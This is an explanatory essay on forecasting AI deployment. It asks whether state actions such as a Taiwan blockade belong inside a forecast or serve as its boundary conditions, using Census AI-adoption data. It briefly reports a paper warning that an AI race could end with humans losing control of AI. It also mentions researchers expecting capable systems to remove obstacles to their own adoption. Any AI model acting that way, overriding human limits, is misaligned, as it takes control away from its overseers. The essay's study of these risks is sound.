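# Geopolitical scenarios as boundary conditions in forecasts of AI deployment

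## What does a forecast of AI deployment claim, and what do geopolitical scenarios add?

A deployment forecast is a claim about how widely or how fast people and organisations will use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It differs from a capability forecast, which is about what those systems will be able to do. For example, predicting that a third of American firms will be using AI in 2028 is a deployment forecast, while predicting that a machine will pass a certain mathematics exam by then is a capability forecast.

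Deployment forecasts often come with geopolitical scenarios, such as China blockading Taiwan, Washington banning the export of a model, or the large powers agreeing to slow down. Each involves a *state action*, meaning a government decision that changes the supply, legality, cost or use of AI. Readers can treat these scenarios as predictions with their own probabilities, in which case the forecaster should account for them in the estimate. Or they can treat them as circumstances in which the estimate no longer applies and the forecaster has to revise it.

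### Capability, deployment and social change

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, separates three stages that people tend to treat as one. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when that capability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. Social change begins when the effects on, for example, productivity, jobs or national security are large enough to measure. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

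The gaps between the stages vary widely. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. ChatGPT, which required only a web browser, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that past gaps will hold for AI.

Governments can interfere at any stage, but they have the most ways to interfere with deployment. Deployment requires chips to run the models, electricity, a legal right to sell and use the product, and a price that ordinary firms will pay, all of which governments set or influence. These conditions have to hold every day in a very large number of places, whereas a capability has to be achieved only once, and a later ban does not undo the discovery. Sarma and colleagues note that legal, regulatory or strategic reasons may keep a system from being available outside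 the company that developed it. Governments can also affect social change, but mostly indirectly. A ban on AI, for example, affects productivity by changing how much AI is used, over years in which many other things also affect productivity. There are exceptions, such as a limit on chips for training new models, which would affect capability first and deployment only later.

### A forecast about American firms

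To check a forecast, a reader needs to know what quantity it predicts, for which population, by what date and on whose measurement. The running example here is the share of American firms that use AI. The US Census Bureau estimates this share every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The survey represents all American businesses with employees except farms, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in "any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The usable series is therefore only about a year old.

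The newest figures are in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table that the consultancy Kent Applied compiles from the Bureau's releases. In the two weeks to 16 November 2025, 17.3% of firms used AI. The share was 19.5% in early May 2026, 21.8% in late July and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October.

Other measures of AI use give very different numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Census figure counts a two-person shop and a hospital chain as one firm each. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%, according to the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. A forecaster has to choose one measure and use it consistently.

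The simplest forecast carries the line on. Between November 2025 and October 2026 the share rose by 7.3 points in about ten and a half months, or 0.69 points a month, and another 26 months at that pace would bring it to a little over 42% in December 2028. But the pace was uneven, and a good deal depends on which stretch one extends:

| Stretch of the series | Points a month | Share in December 2028, counting on from 24.6% in October 2026 |
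|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to early May 2026 | 0.40 | 35% |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | 0.69 | 42% |
| Early May to early October 2026 | 1.0 | 51% |

That is a spread of sixteen points before any government has acted. A line drawn at the end of July 2026, with the data to that date, would have given 37%. The Census Bureau selects a new sample every year, and according to the dates in its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, the previous sample ended on 26 July 2026. Part of the steep rise since then may come from a change in who answers.

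The running forecast is therefore cautious. It says that at least 35% of American firms will report using AI by December 2028, which would narrowly come true even if growth slowed to its pace in the first half-year. By the Census Bureau's count, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms reported using AI in May 2026, so the forecast has American firms overall reaching about that level two and a half years later.

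The number follows from a causal account, or *thesis*. Here the thesis is that AI tools keep getting cheaper and more useful, that software vendors build them into products which small firms already pay for, and that firms copy their competitors. Without such an account, there is no reason to expect a trend to continue. Firms' own plans modestly support the idea of steady growth. Early in 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that, the Federal Reserve (2026) reports. Firms' answers in the winter of 2025–26 pointed to 22% within six months, and the late-July figure was 21.8%. But six months is a short horizon, and two accurate predictions in calm conditions reveal little about what firms would do if the tools became scarce or illegal.

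Politics can also affect how AI use is measured. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order imposes nothing on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). But since 19 October the Bureau's survey has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as the blogger Willison found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In the first results after the change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Two weeks later "yes" was up to 25.0%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the initial shift, as IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They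 Use AI* stresses. The order is not a state action in the sense above, because it did not change the supply, legality, cost or use of AI, but it could still change the figure used to judge the forecast. The running example therefore counts the firms that answer "yes" to the question about any business function, whatever the Bureau calls the technology.

### Where scenarios come from

A *scenario* describes a course of events, with or without a probability. Most histories of the method begin with Herman Kahn, who worked on military problems at RAND in the 1950s and described the future in stories, as if people living in it had written them. He borrowed the word "scenario" for these stories. In business, the method owes most to Pierre Wack, who started using it at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. Corporate planners of the time often worked from a single "official future", usually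 a straight line through current trends, like the line to December 2028 in the running example. The oil shock of 1973 upset such plans across the energy industry, and many large companies took up scenarios afterwards. The evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions remains anecdotal, and most of it comes from Shell.

*Scenarios for Future US-China Competition*, a Hoover Institution chapter by Magistad, applies the method to chips and Taiwan. A working group of more than two dozen experts listed over two hundred forces that could shape the decade to 2032. A smaller team cut the list to forty and then to two: whether the world economy grows more open or splits into blocs, and whether China or the United States and its partners lead in technology. The possible combinations give four futures. In one, "Cold War 2.0", trade stays mostly within an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and fear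 of a blockade of Taiwan has grown, though China does not take control of the island.

Magistad stresses that the four scenarios are plausible futures, not predictions. The real future will probably mix them, or move from one to another. A scenario detailed enough to plan around is also very unlikely to happen exactly as described, because some of its details will almost certainly be wrong. And once planners assign probabilities to a set of scenarios, they are tempted to prepare for the most likely one and ignore the rest. The group's aim was preparation. Some actions make sense in all four futures, while others help in one and do harm in another, and it is useful to work out which are which before the early signs appear.

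Sarma and colleagues recommend approaching forecasts of AI the way defence planners approach a crisis over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is harder for a forecaster who has published a number, because they have either allowed for the crisis in that number or left it out.

For an *unconditional forecast*, the forecaster weighs every way the relevant conditions might turn out, including the bad ones, and gives a single probability or value. A *conditional forecast* gives a probability or value assuming that a named condition holds. If F stands for "at least 35% of firms use AI by December 2028" and B for "China blockades Taiwan before then", the unconditional forecast is P(F), and one possible conditional forecast is P(F | not B), the probability of F given that there is no blockade. People confuse the two because casual prose states both as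 "firms will probably reach 35%".

### What "boundary condition" means

The term "boundary conditions" comes from mathematics and physics, where its meaning is slightly different from the one needed here. Suppose a physicist wants to know the temperature u at each point x along a metal rod over time t. The heat equation, ∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x², relates how fast each point warms or cools to the temperatures around it (α is a property of the metal). Infinitely many temperature histories satisfy that equation. To single one out, the physicist must also specify the rod's initial temperatures and the conditions at its two ends, which are called the boundary conditions. For example, ice might hold one end at 0°C while steam holds the other at 100°C. Replacing the ice with warm water would change the solution, but the equation would still hold.

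In social science, a *scope condition* is a circumstance that must hold for a theory to apply. A theory of price competition, for example, might cover only markets where buyers can compare prices. It makes no prediction about other markets, so what happens in them can't prove it wrong. Management researchers often call this a boundary condition too, which can cause confusion.

The social scientist's sense of *boundary condition* is the one that matters for forecasts. It is a stated circumstance outside which the forecaster does not claim that the thesis holds. A forecaster must also revise the thesis when that circumstance no longer holds. Sarma and colleagues give an example without using the term. They largely assume that investment and improvement in AI will continue on their present course, and they list what could end it, including credit tightening and regulatory intervention. In a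 long stagnation, they write, questions about the date of human-level AI would recede and other kinds of analysis would matter more. They do not develop that alternative in detail, so most of the required revision is missing.

Milder state actions are more like boundary conditions. If Congress put a small tax on AI services, the forecaster could keep the whole thesis about cheap tools and imitation, enter a higher price and predict a somewhat lower share.

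### One blockade, read twice

A blockade of Taiwan is a harder case. Suppose Chinese ships close the island's ports in 2027 and chip exports stop. According to Magistad, almost all leading-edge chips come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so the world would lose most of its supply of the chips that new AI capacity depends on.

Read as a prediction, this is a claim about what will happen, so it needs a probability. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the blockade is before December 2028 and what share of firms would use AI if it happened, and account for both in the published figure. A reader who thinks a blockade is more likely than the forecaster does should expect a lower figure, and can debate Chinese intentions with the forecaster. In December 2028, the Census number alone determines whether the forecast was right, regardless of what has happened in the Taiwan Strait.

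A forecaster who uses the blockade scenario as a boundary condition takes no position on whether a blockade will happen. The forecaster claims only that at least 35% of firms will use AI by December 2028 as long as chips keep leaving Taiwan. The condition is there because the forecast depends on AI tools continuing to get cheaper, which they might not do if the ports were shut. Someone who expects a blockade and someone who thinks one is nearly impossible can both accept this forecast. If a blockade happens, the forecaster needs to issue a new number. The forecast is wrong if there is no blockade and the Census Bureau finds that only 31% of firms use AI in December 2028.

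## What is the case for reading the scenarios as forecasts?

A blockade of Taiwan would affect people who rely on a forecast of AI use even if the forecaster set the blockade aside as a boundary condition. This is the main reason to give such scenarios probabilities and include them in the forecast. Two other reasons are that some of what governments do may be predictable, and that readers tend to supply their own probabilities when an author gives none.

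### The probability a decision needs

Suppose a software company is considering an AI product for small firms. The product would cost $8.2 million to build. It would bring in $10 million if at least 35% of American firms use AI by December 2028, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth building only if the probability of reaching 35% is above 82%. Suppose also that a forecaster puts that probability at 85% without a blockade of Taiwan and at 40% with one. (All these figures are invented to show the arithmetic.) With F for reaching 35% and B for a blockade before then, the unconditional forecast is

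P(F) = P(F | not B) × P(not B) + P(F | B) × P(B).

If the chance of a blockade is 10%, the overall probability is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 80.5%. A company that saw only the 85% figure would build the product and expect to make $300,000. Once it accounts for the chance of a blockade, it should expect to lose $150,000 by building it.

The company could do this calculation itself if it had the two conditional forecasts and a view on Taiwan. But forecasters who assume peace usually publish only the forecast for peace, and few software companies have a considered view of Chinese intentions.

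The blockade is also only one of many possible shocks. If there were five independent shocks, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A forecaster who set each one aside as unlikely would leave out all the outcomes in that 41%.

### Ten factors and their product

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) included such shocks in a broader estimate of the probability of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). They define this as AI that can do almost all human work for $25 an hour or less, on a large scale. They listed ten conditions that must all be met by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the probabilities.

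| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Operating cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
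| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

Regulation and war, the two state actions in the table, together halve the final probability from about 0.8% to 0.4%. The first five steps, which concern technology and industry, reduce the probability almost a hundredfold. Readers who find 0.4% absurdly low therefore disagree mostly with the technology estimates, which date from 2023. The treatment of regulation and war is more relevant to this report.

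Several commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, thought the paper committed what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Any outcome can be made to look very unlikely by listing enough stages on the way to it, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 list of six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, which gave him about a 2% chance. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had drawn the fallacy from two examples, only one of which had clearly failed, and that businesses successfully use the same method to estimate how many prospects will become customers.

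A related objection is that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A comment under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetrical, the method gives 1 in 32 when the right answer is 1 in 2. In AI, very efficient algorithms might make up for a shortage of chips.

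A forecaster can multiply probabilities even when the events are not independent. For any two events, P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A), as long as the forecaster estimates the second number for a world in which A has happened. Some readers also objected that the factors must be independent, and that cheap AI and mass production of chips clearly go together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had estimated their probabilities conditionally, and that their forecast for chip production on its own would have been much lower than 46%. It is still unclear whether they fully imagined the world that each estimate assumed.

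The pair's 30% chance of derailment by war probably doesn't account for the success of the earlier steps. One commenter pointed out that the fifth step assumes a massive increase in chip production. Much less would then depend on Taiwan, so 30% looks too high. The pair called this a great criticism and accepted that they may have relied too much on where factories are today. The commenter made a similar point about regulation. Rules strict enough to derail AI would probably have slowed algorithms and hardware too, so they are less likely to be in force if all five technical steps have succeeded. Both mistakes make the final figure too low.

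The table also leaves out events that would speed AI up. The same commenter suggested three that could bring delayed AI progress back on schedule: an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, the final probability would be about 14%, more than thirty times the original. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. The commenter conceded that a delay of decades would be hard to make up. Another commenter pointed out that even a war might help. When one of the pair asked how likely it was that an invasion of Taiwan would raise the odds of transformative AGI by 2043, this commenter guessed 20%, but higher if the war began by about 2030 and almost zero if it began in 2041.

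War may delay AI rather than stop it, and a delay counts against the forecast only if it pushes AGI past 2043. The pair expect the loss of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to delay AGI by a handful of years while the chip designer Nvidia books capacity at Samsung, adapts its designs and waits for new factories. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in the last five or ten years before the deadline, they give such a delay about an even chance of making it late. The same war would lower the odds less if the deadline were 2060. The deadline for the forecast about American firms is barely two years away, so a war that halted growth in AI use for three years would make that forecast fail just as surely as one that halted it for good.

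Not everyone needs the overall probability, however. The commenter who suggested the three events that would speed AI up did not much object to the 70% for regulation, but would leave it out of most conversations about the risks of AI because their purpose is to tell people what will happen if nobody acts. Similarly, it would be odd to give a senator deciding how to vote on an AI bill a forecast that already includes a 30% chance of the bill passing.

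### How predictable are governments?

An unconditional forecast is only as good as the probabilities it assigns to state actions. Political predictions have a poor reputation, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that rapid AI progress would make them easier. Dozens of factors usually determine how states behave. According to the paper, if AI advances fast enough, access to AI capabilities would outweigh all the other factors, and forecasters would have only one factor to track.

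*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks of AI research, whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest. The leader's advantage would then grow until the leader could overpower every other state. The great powers would foresee this and race, and states that fell behind might attack the leader's AI programme while they still could. The paper concludes that the race would end with one power permanently dominating the world, a war between the great powers, or people losing control of the AI, which could lead to human extinction.

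The argument depends on two large assumptions. The first is that governments will not set up international mechanisms able to prevent dangerous AI development, but whether governments will agree to restrain AI is one of the main things a forecaster would want to predict. The second is that progress will be fast. If AI levels off before it can automate AI research, several factors matter again, and the outcome becomes harder to predict. The executive summary of *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives no detailed forecast for that case. The forecast about American firms could come true either way, since 35% of them could be using AI even if it never automates research.

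The single factor may not be enough even with fast progress. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to study the same rivalry. It finds that each state does best by racing if the players think the harm from losing control would be smaller than the expected benefit of supremacy, but that a moratorium can be in each state's interest if they think the harm would be larger. Two governments with the same AI capabilities might therefore race or stop, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise assumes that superintelligence could decide the future of state power, but concludes that racing to build it is self-defeating.

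Those beliefs vary widely. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some actors will treat AI as a winner-take-all contest and others will not, and the evidence that could settle who is right may arrive too late to help. So a forecaster has to predict what leaders will believe about AI as well as what it will be able to do.

Researchers at RAND have reached mixed results. In one RAND model of the race towards AGI, incentives favour acceleration until states design ways to coordinate, which supports the prediction of a race. Another tracks how advanced each bloc's technology is, how widely it is deployed, and how much hardware and capital the bloc has. Depending on the assumptions, the rivals draw level or the gap between them grows irreversibly. The researchers varied the assumptions in their simulations because many key factors remain deeply uncertain.

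States also have reasons to act that have nothing to do with AI. China is building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could come before either side is much concerned with AGI, a risk that someone following only AI capabilities would miss.

Despite these objections, some state actions are predictable enough to include in a forecast. Once a legislature has passed a law and set a date for it to take effect, a forecaster can usually count on it, and an export control that has lasted through several administrations will probably last another year. Leaving these out because they are political would discard good information. But a blockade, a ban on a leading model or a treaty between great powers is much harder to predict, and these are the state actions that would change AI use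 the most.

### What readers do without probabilities

Climate scientists have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to read scenarios as forecasts. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. It did not assign them probabilities or call any of them the most likely.

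The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 to experts withholding probabilities. He argued that policymakers can't judge how serious a danger is without some idea of its likelihood, and that they will assign their own probabilities if the experts don't. The IPCC (2007), summarising this side of the debate, added that policymakers would do so without the established techniques for controlling bias.

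Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. Physical scientists can often base probabilities on repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat the 21st century to measure how often solar power becomes cheap. Emissions depend on technologies, politics and choices that do not exist yet. The IPCC report of 2007 describes this as "deep uncertainty", in which experts do not know or do not agree how the system works, and any probabilities they give may overstate what they know.

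Schneider's prediction came true later in July 2001, when climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight because the IPCC had not assigned any weights. Equal weights are still probabilities, and they made the probability of each kind of scenario depend on how many of that kind the IPCC happened to include.

The best-known misreading came later and concerned RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that researchers developed in 2011 for use in climate models. It would warm the world by nearly 5°C above preindustrial levels by 2100. Its creators meant it as a "very high baseline emission scenario", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. "Baseline" here means a world without new climate policy, and "very high" means the upper end of the range of such worlds. Many users overlooked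 "very high". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that experts, policymakers and the media widely treated an unlikely, high-risk future as the likely "business as usual" outcome. GB News' *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable* quotes their observation that RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100.

Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, describe the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They drop the successor to RCP8.5 because its emissions have become "implausible", given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. The new top scenario has lower emissions, though warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*.

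The new set also comes with clearer instructions. Pielke, a critic of how researchers used RCP8.5, quotes passages on his site *The Honest Broker* that describe the High scenario as exploratory, supposing a deep departure from current political and technological trends, and the Medium scenario as a benchmark for the consequences of current policies. These instructions offer less than Schneider wanted. But calling a scenario "implausible" is a judgement of likelihood, so the modellers now make a rough version of the judgement that Grubler and Nakicenovic refused to make.

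Even so, some people read the change as an admission of failure. Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. He was treating a scenario as a failed forecast.

The episode supports Schneider's view of how readers behave. They would have been less likely to mistake the scenario for business as usual if it had come with a stated probability of, say, 5% instead of the words "very high baseline". But the episode also supports Grubler and Nakicenovic on how little the experts could have known. Climate policy and cheap renewables are two of the reasons for dropping the scenario, and experts would have had to predict both to give it a good probability in 2001.

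### Detailed stories seem too likely

There is good evidence that any probabilities forecasters give to scenarios will be distorted. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), describes an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland in 1983.

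An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future that contains both contains a suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension and made the story easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. They found a smaller effect of the same kind when they asked about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The average estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

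Since different people answered the two versions, no individual contradicted themselves, and the experiment can't show which estimate was further from the truth. The group that read about Poland may have guessed too high, or the other group may have guessed too low because they didn't think of a way a break could happen. Either way, the estimate depended on how much of the story the analysts had read. Similarly, with AI, "China closes Taiwan's ports, chip prices triple, and American firms give up their AI tools" may seem likelier than "American firms give up their AI tools", although the second includes the first and every other way firms could come to give up the tools.

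The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem when experts worked through several scenarios at once. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. In some exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, he had experts break broad outcomes into more specific scenarios and judge how likely each was. The outcomes were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have summed to one, but after the exercises they summed to more. Experts found each scenario more likely after considering it closely, and they didn't lower their estimates for the others to compensate.

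Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes generally forecast better, but the scenario exercises inflated their probabilities more than the hedgehogs', because foxes found it easier to imagine ways each story could come true. The exercises also tended to make experts expect too much change, since there are many stories about upheaval and few about things staying as they are. This is a serious problem for a forecaster who wants to include a blockade, an export ban and a treaty in one number. If each gets too high a probability, the ordinary future in which none of them happens gets too low a one.

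Forecasters can reduce the damage by giving probabilities to single events and not to whole scenarios. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop on four scenarios for the world in 2030. The participants identified developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and then forecast answers to specific questions about them. For example, the median probability that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards AI hardware. But on average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative.

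### The record of geopolitical forecasters

Tetlock's experts also forecast badly without scenario exercises. On average they were little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

Defenders of geopolitical forecasting reply that these experts had no training in probability and little feedback, and that better forecasters exist. The evidence comes mainly from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams gave probabilities for questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average of (p − o)², where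 p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams, and most of them kept performing well in later years, which luck would not explain. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved scores by 6 to 11% over four years of the tournament.

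So some people can predict political events, and others can learn to do it better. But most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and Tetlock and Gardner note that the accuracy of the experts in the earlier study declined towards chance about five years out. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. A Chinese takeover of Taiwan would be closer to a border change.

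Rare events also make it hard to find out which forecaster is right. Suppose one puts the chance of a blockade at 2% a year and another at 5%. Over the 26 months from October 2026 to December 2028, these come to about 4% and 10.5%. If there is no blockade, the first forecaster had given that outcome 96% and the second 89.5%, so the result barely favours the first. Their records on other questions may help, but only if skill at predicting elections and summits carries over to predicting wars.

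The disagreement will often not matter much. With the invented figures for the software company, the first forecaster's view of Taiwan gives an 83% chance that at least 35% of firms will use AI, and the second's gives 80%. Most people could use either number, but the company needs at least 82%, so it should build the product only if the first forecaster is right. It will probably still not know which forecaster was right by December 2028.

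## What does it mean to read the scenarios as boundary conditions?

The two forecasters in that example disagree only about Taiwan. If both read the blockade as a boundary condition, they can publish the same forecast for American firms and leave Chinese intentions to people who study them. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for this kind of restraint in "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", a 1948 lecture directed mainly at Marxists.

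### Popper on prediction and prophecy

Popper argued that most scientific predictions are conditional. A physicist can say under what conditions a boiler will explode, and an economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal trade. Neither is claiming that those conditions will occur. In his account, Marxists misunderstood this when they believed that social scientists should predict revolutions the way astronomers predict eclipses.

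A scientist can make a conditional prediction unconditional by establishing that its condition holds. In Popper's example, a doctor who knows that scarlet fever produces a certain rash can predict that a patient will get the rash once the patient is diagnosed with scarlet fever. The doctor can check the condition by examining the patient today, but a forecaster making an unconditional prediction about 2035 has to know that the conditions will still hold then, which is a second prediction with conditions of its own.

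Astronomers avoid this problem because they study a system that is well isolated, stationary and recurrent. Popper argued that long-range unconditional predictions follow from conditional ones only for such systems. The solar system is isolated because immense empty space separates it from anything that might disturb it, stationary because it is not developing into something else, and recurrent because the planets keep returning to the same positions. Biologists can predict the life cycles of animals for similar reasons, as long as they ignore the slow changes of evolution. Popper considered such systems very rare in nature and was sure that modern society was not one. He accepted that parts of history repeat, such as the rise of new tyrannies, but argued that the most striking developments happen in conditions that have never existed before, for example after a scientific discovery.

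### Does AI deployment qualify?

AI deployment is not isolated. The running forecast rests on a thesis about cheaper tools, software vendors and firms that copy their competitors, and all three depend on chips, electricity and laws that the thesis does not explain. A forecast can also change what it predicts. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace became a target for the semiconductor industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues recount. A widely read forecast that a third of firms will soon use AI might likewise persuade some managers to buy AI tools.

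AI adoption does not look stationary. Growth in the Census share rose from 0.40 to 1.0 points a month within a year. Firms deciding in 2028 whether to use AI will also be choosing among products that do not exist yet. Some researchers expect a deeper change, in which very capable systems adapt themselves to each organisation and remove the obstacles to their own adoption. That would change how AI spreads as well as how fast.

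The case for recurrence is better for technology adoption. Firms have adopted electric motors, telephones, computers and websites, and adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as few non-users remain. People who expect AI to spread slowly see it as another such technology, which firms can't fully use until they have dealt with liability, regulation and the reorganisation of work. People who expect it to spread fast reply that software needs no new wiring. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the current evidence can settle the matter. AI has reached users at record speed with little visible effect on national productivity, which fits both slow integration by firms and the early stage of a transformation as large as electrification. The general shape of adoption may recur, but forecasting a date also requires an estimate of the pace.

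A forecaster therefore can't derive the share of firms using AI in 2040 from a thesis about tools and imitation. The forecast for December 2028 has a firmer basis, for the same reason that biologists can predict life cycles. Most of the firms that the Census Bureau will survey then already exist, and many already pay for software into which vendors are building AI. *Predictions* (2009), a blog post on social science, gives a milder version of Popper's view that fits this case. It defends predictions of limited outcomes that give a range of possibilities with probabilities and rest on known causes, but warns that unrecognised causes may intervene.

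The superforecasters in the IARPA tournament gave useful probabilities for political events without deriving them from laws of history. This is a good objection to anyone who takes Popper to have shown that unconditional forecasts are worthless. The thesis about tools and imitation supports an estimate of AI use if chip supplies continue, but it gives no reason to put the chance of a blockade at 2% rather than 20%. For that, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as how often states have blockaded their neighbours or what China's navy is doing. An unconditional forecast merges these two estimates into a single number, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell how much each contributed.

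### Scope conditions in social theory

Social scientists have long discussed where their theories stop applying. The management scholar David Whetten wrote in "What Constitutes a Theoretical Contribution?" (1989) that a complete theory names the factors that matter, explains how and why they are related, and specifies who it applies to, where and when. Busse, Kach and Wagner (2017), in *Boundary Conditions*, use the same "who, where, when" for boundary conditions, but find that researchers still have only a rather vague account of what these are and how to look for them. They end with twelve suggestions, which they call tentative. According to the summary in Social Science Space's *Defining and Exploring Boundary Conditions* (2016), they also think that exploring these limits makes research more useful to practitioners.

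The Census survey defines the "who" and "where" of the running forecast. The "when" is harder because the forecaster has to name both the end date, December 2028, and the circumstances the thesis depends on, such as whether vendors can buy chips and whether firms may legally use AI.

Whetten complained that few theorists do this, because they tend to think about a phenomenon only in familiar surroundings and at one point in time. The Census series has the same weakness. Throughout the year it covers, Taiwan kept exporting chips and ordinary American firms were free to buy AI tools. Because neither condition changed, the data can't show how much of the growth depended on them, so a forecaster has to work that out from the thesis.

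Boundary conditions cause more problems for a forecaster than for a theorist. If a market falls outside the scope of a theory of price competition, a researcher can test the theory on other markets. A forecast for December 2028 has only one chance to be tested. If it assumes that Washington won't ban a leading model, and Washington does, nobody will learn whether 35% of firms would have used AI without the ban. Each condition the forecaster adds makes it more likely that the forecast will never be tested. The forecaster also has to produce a revised forecast when a condition fails, whereas the theorist can leave regulated markets to other theories.

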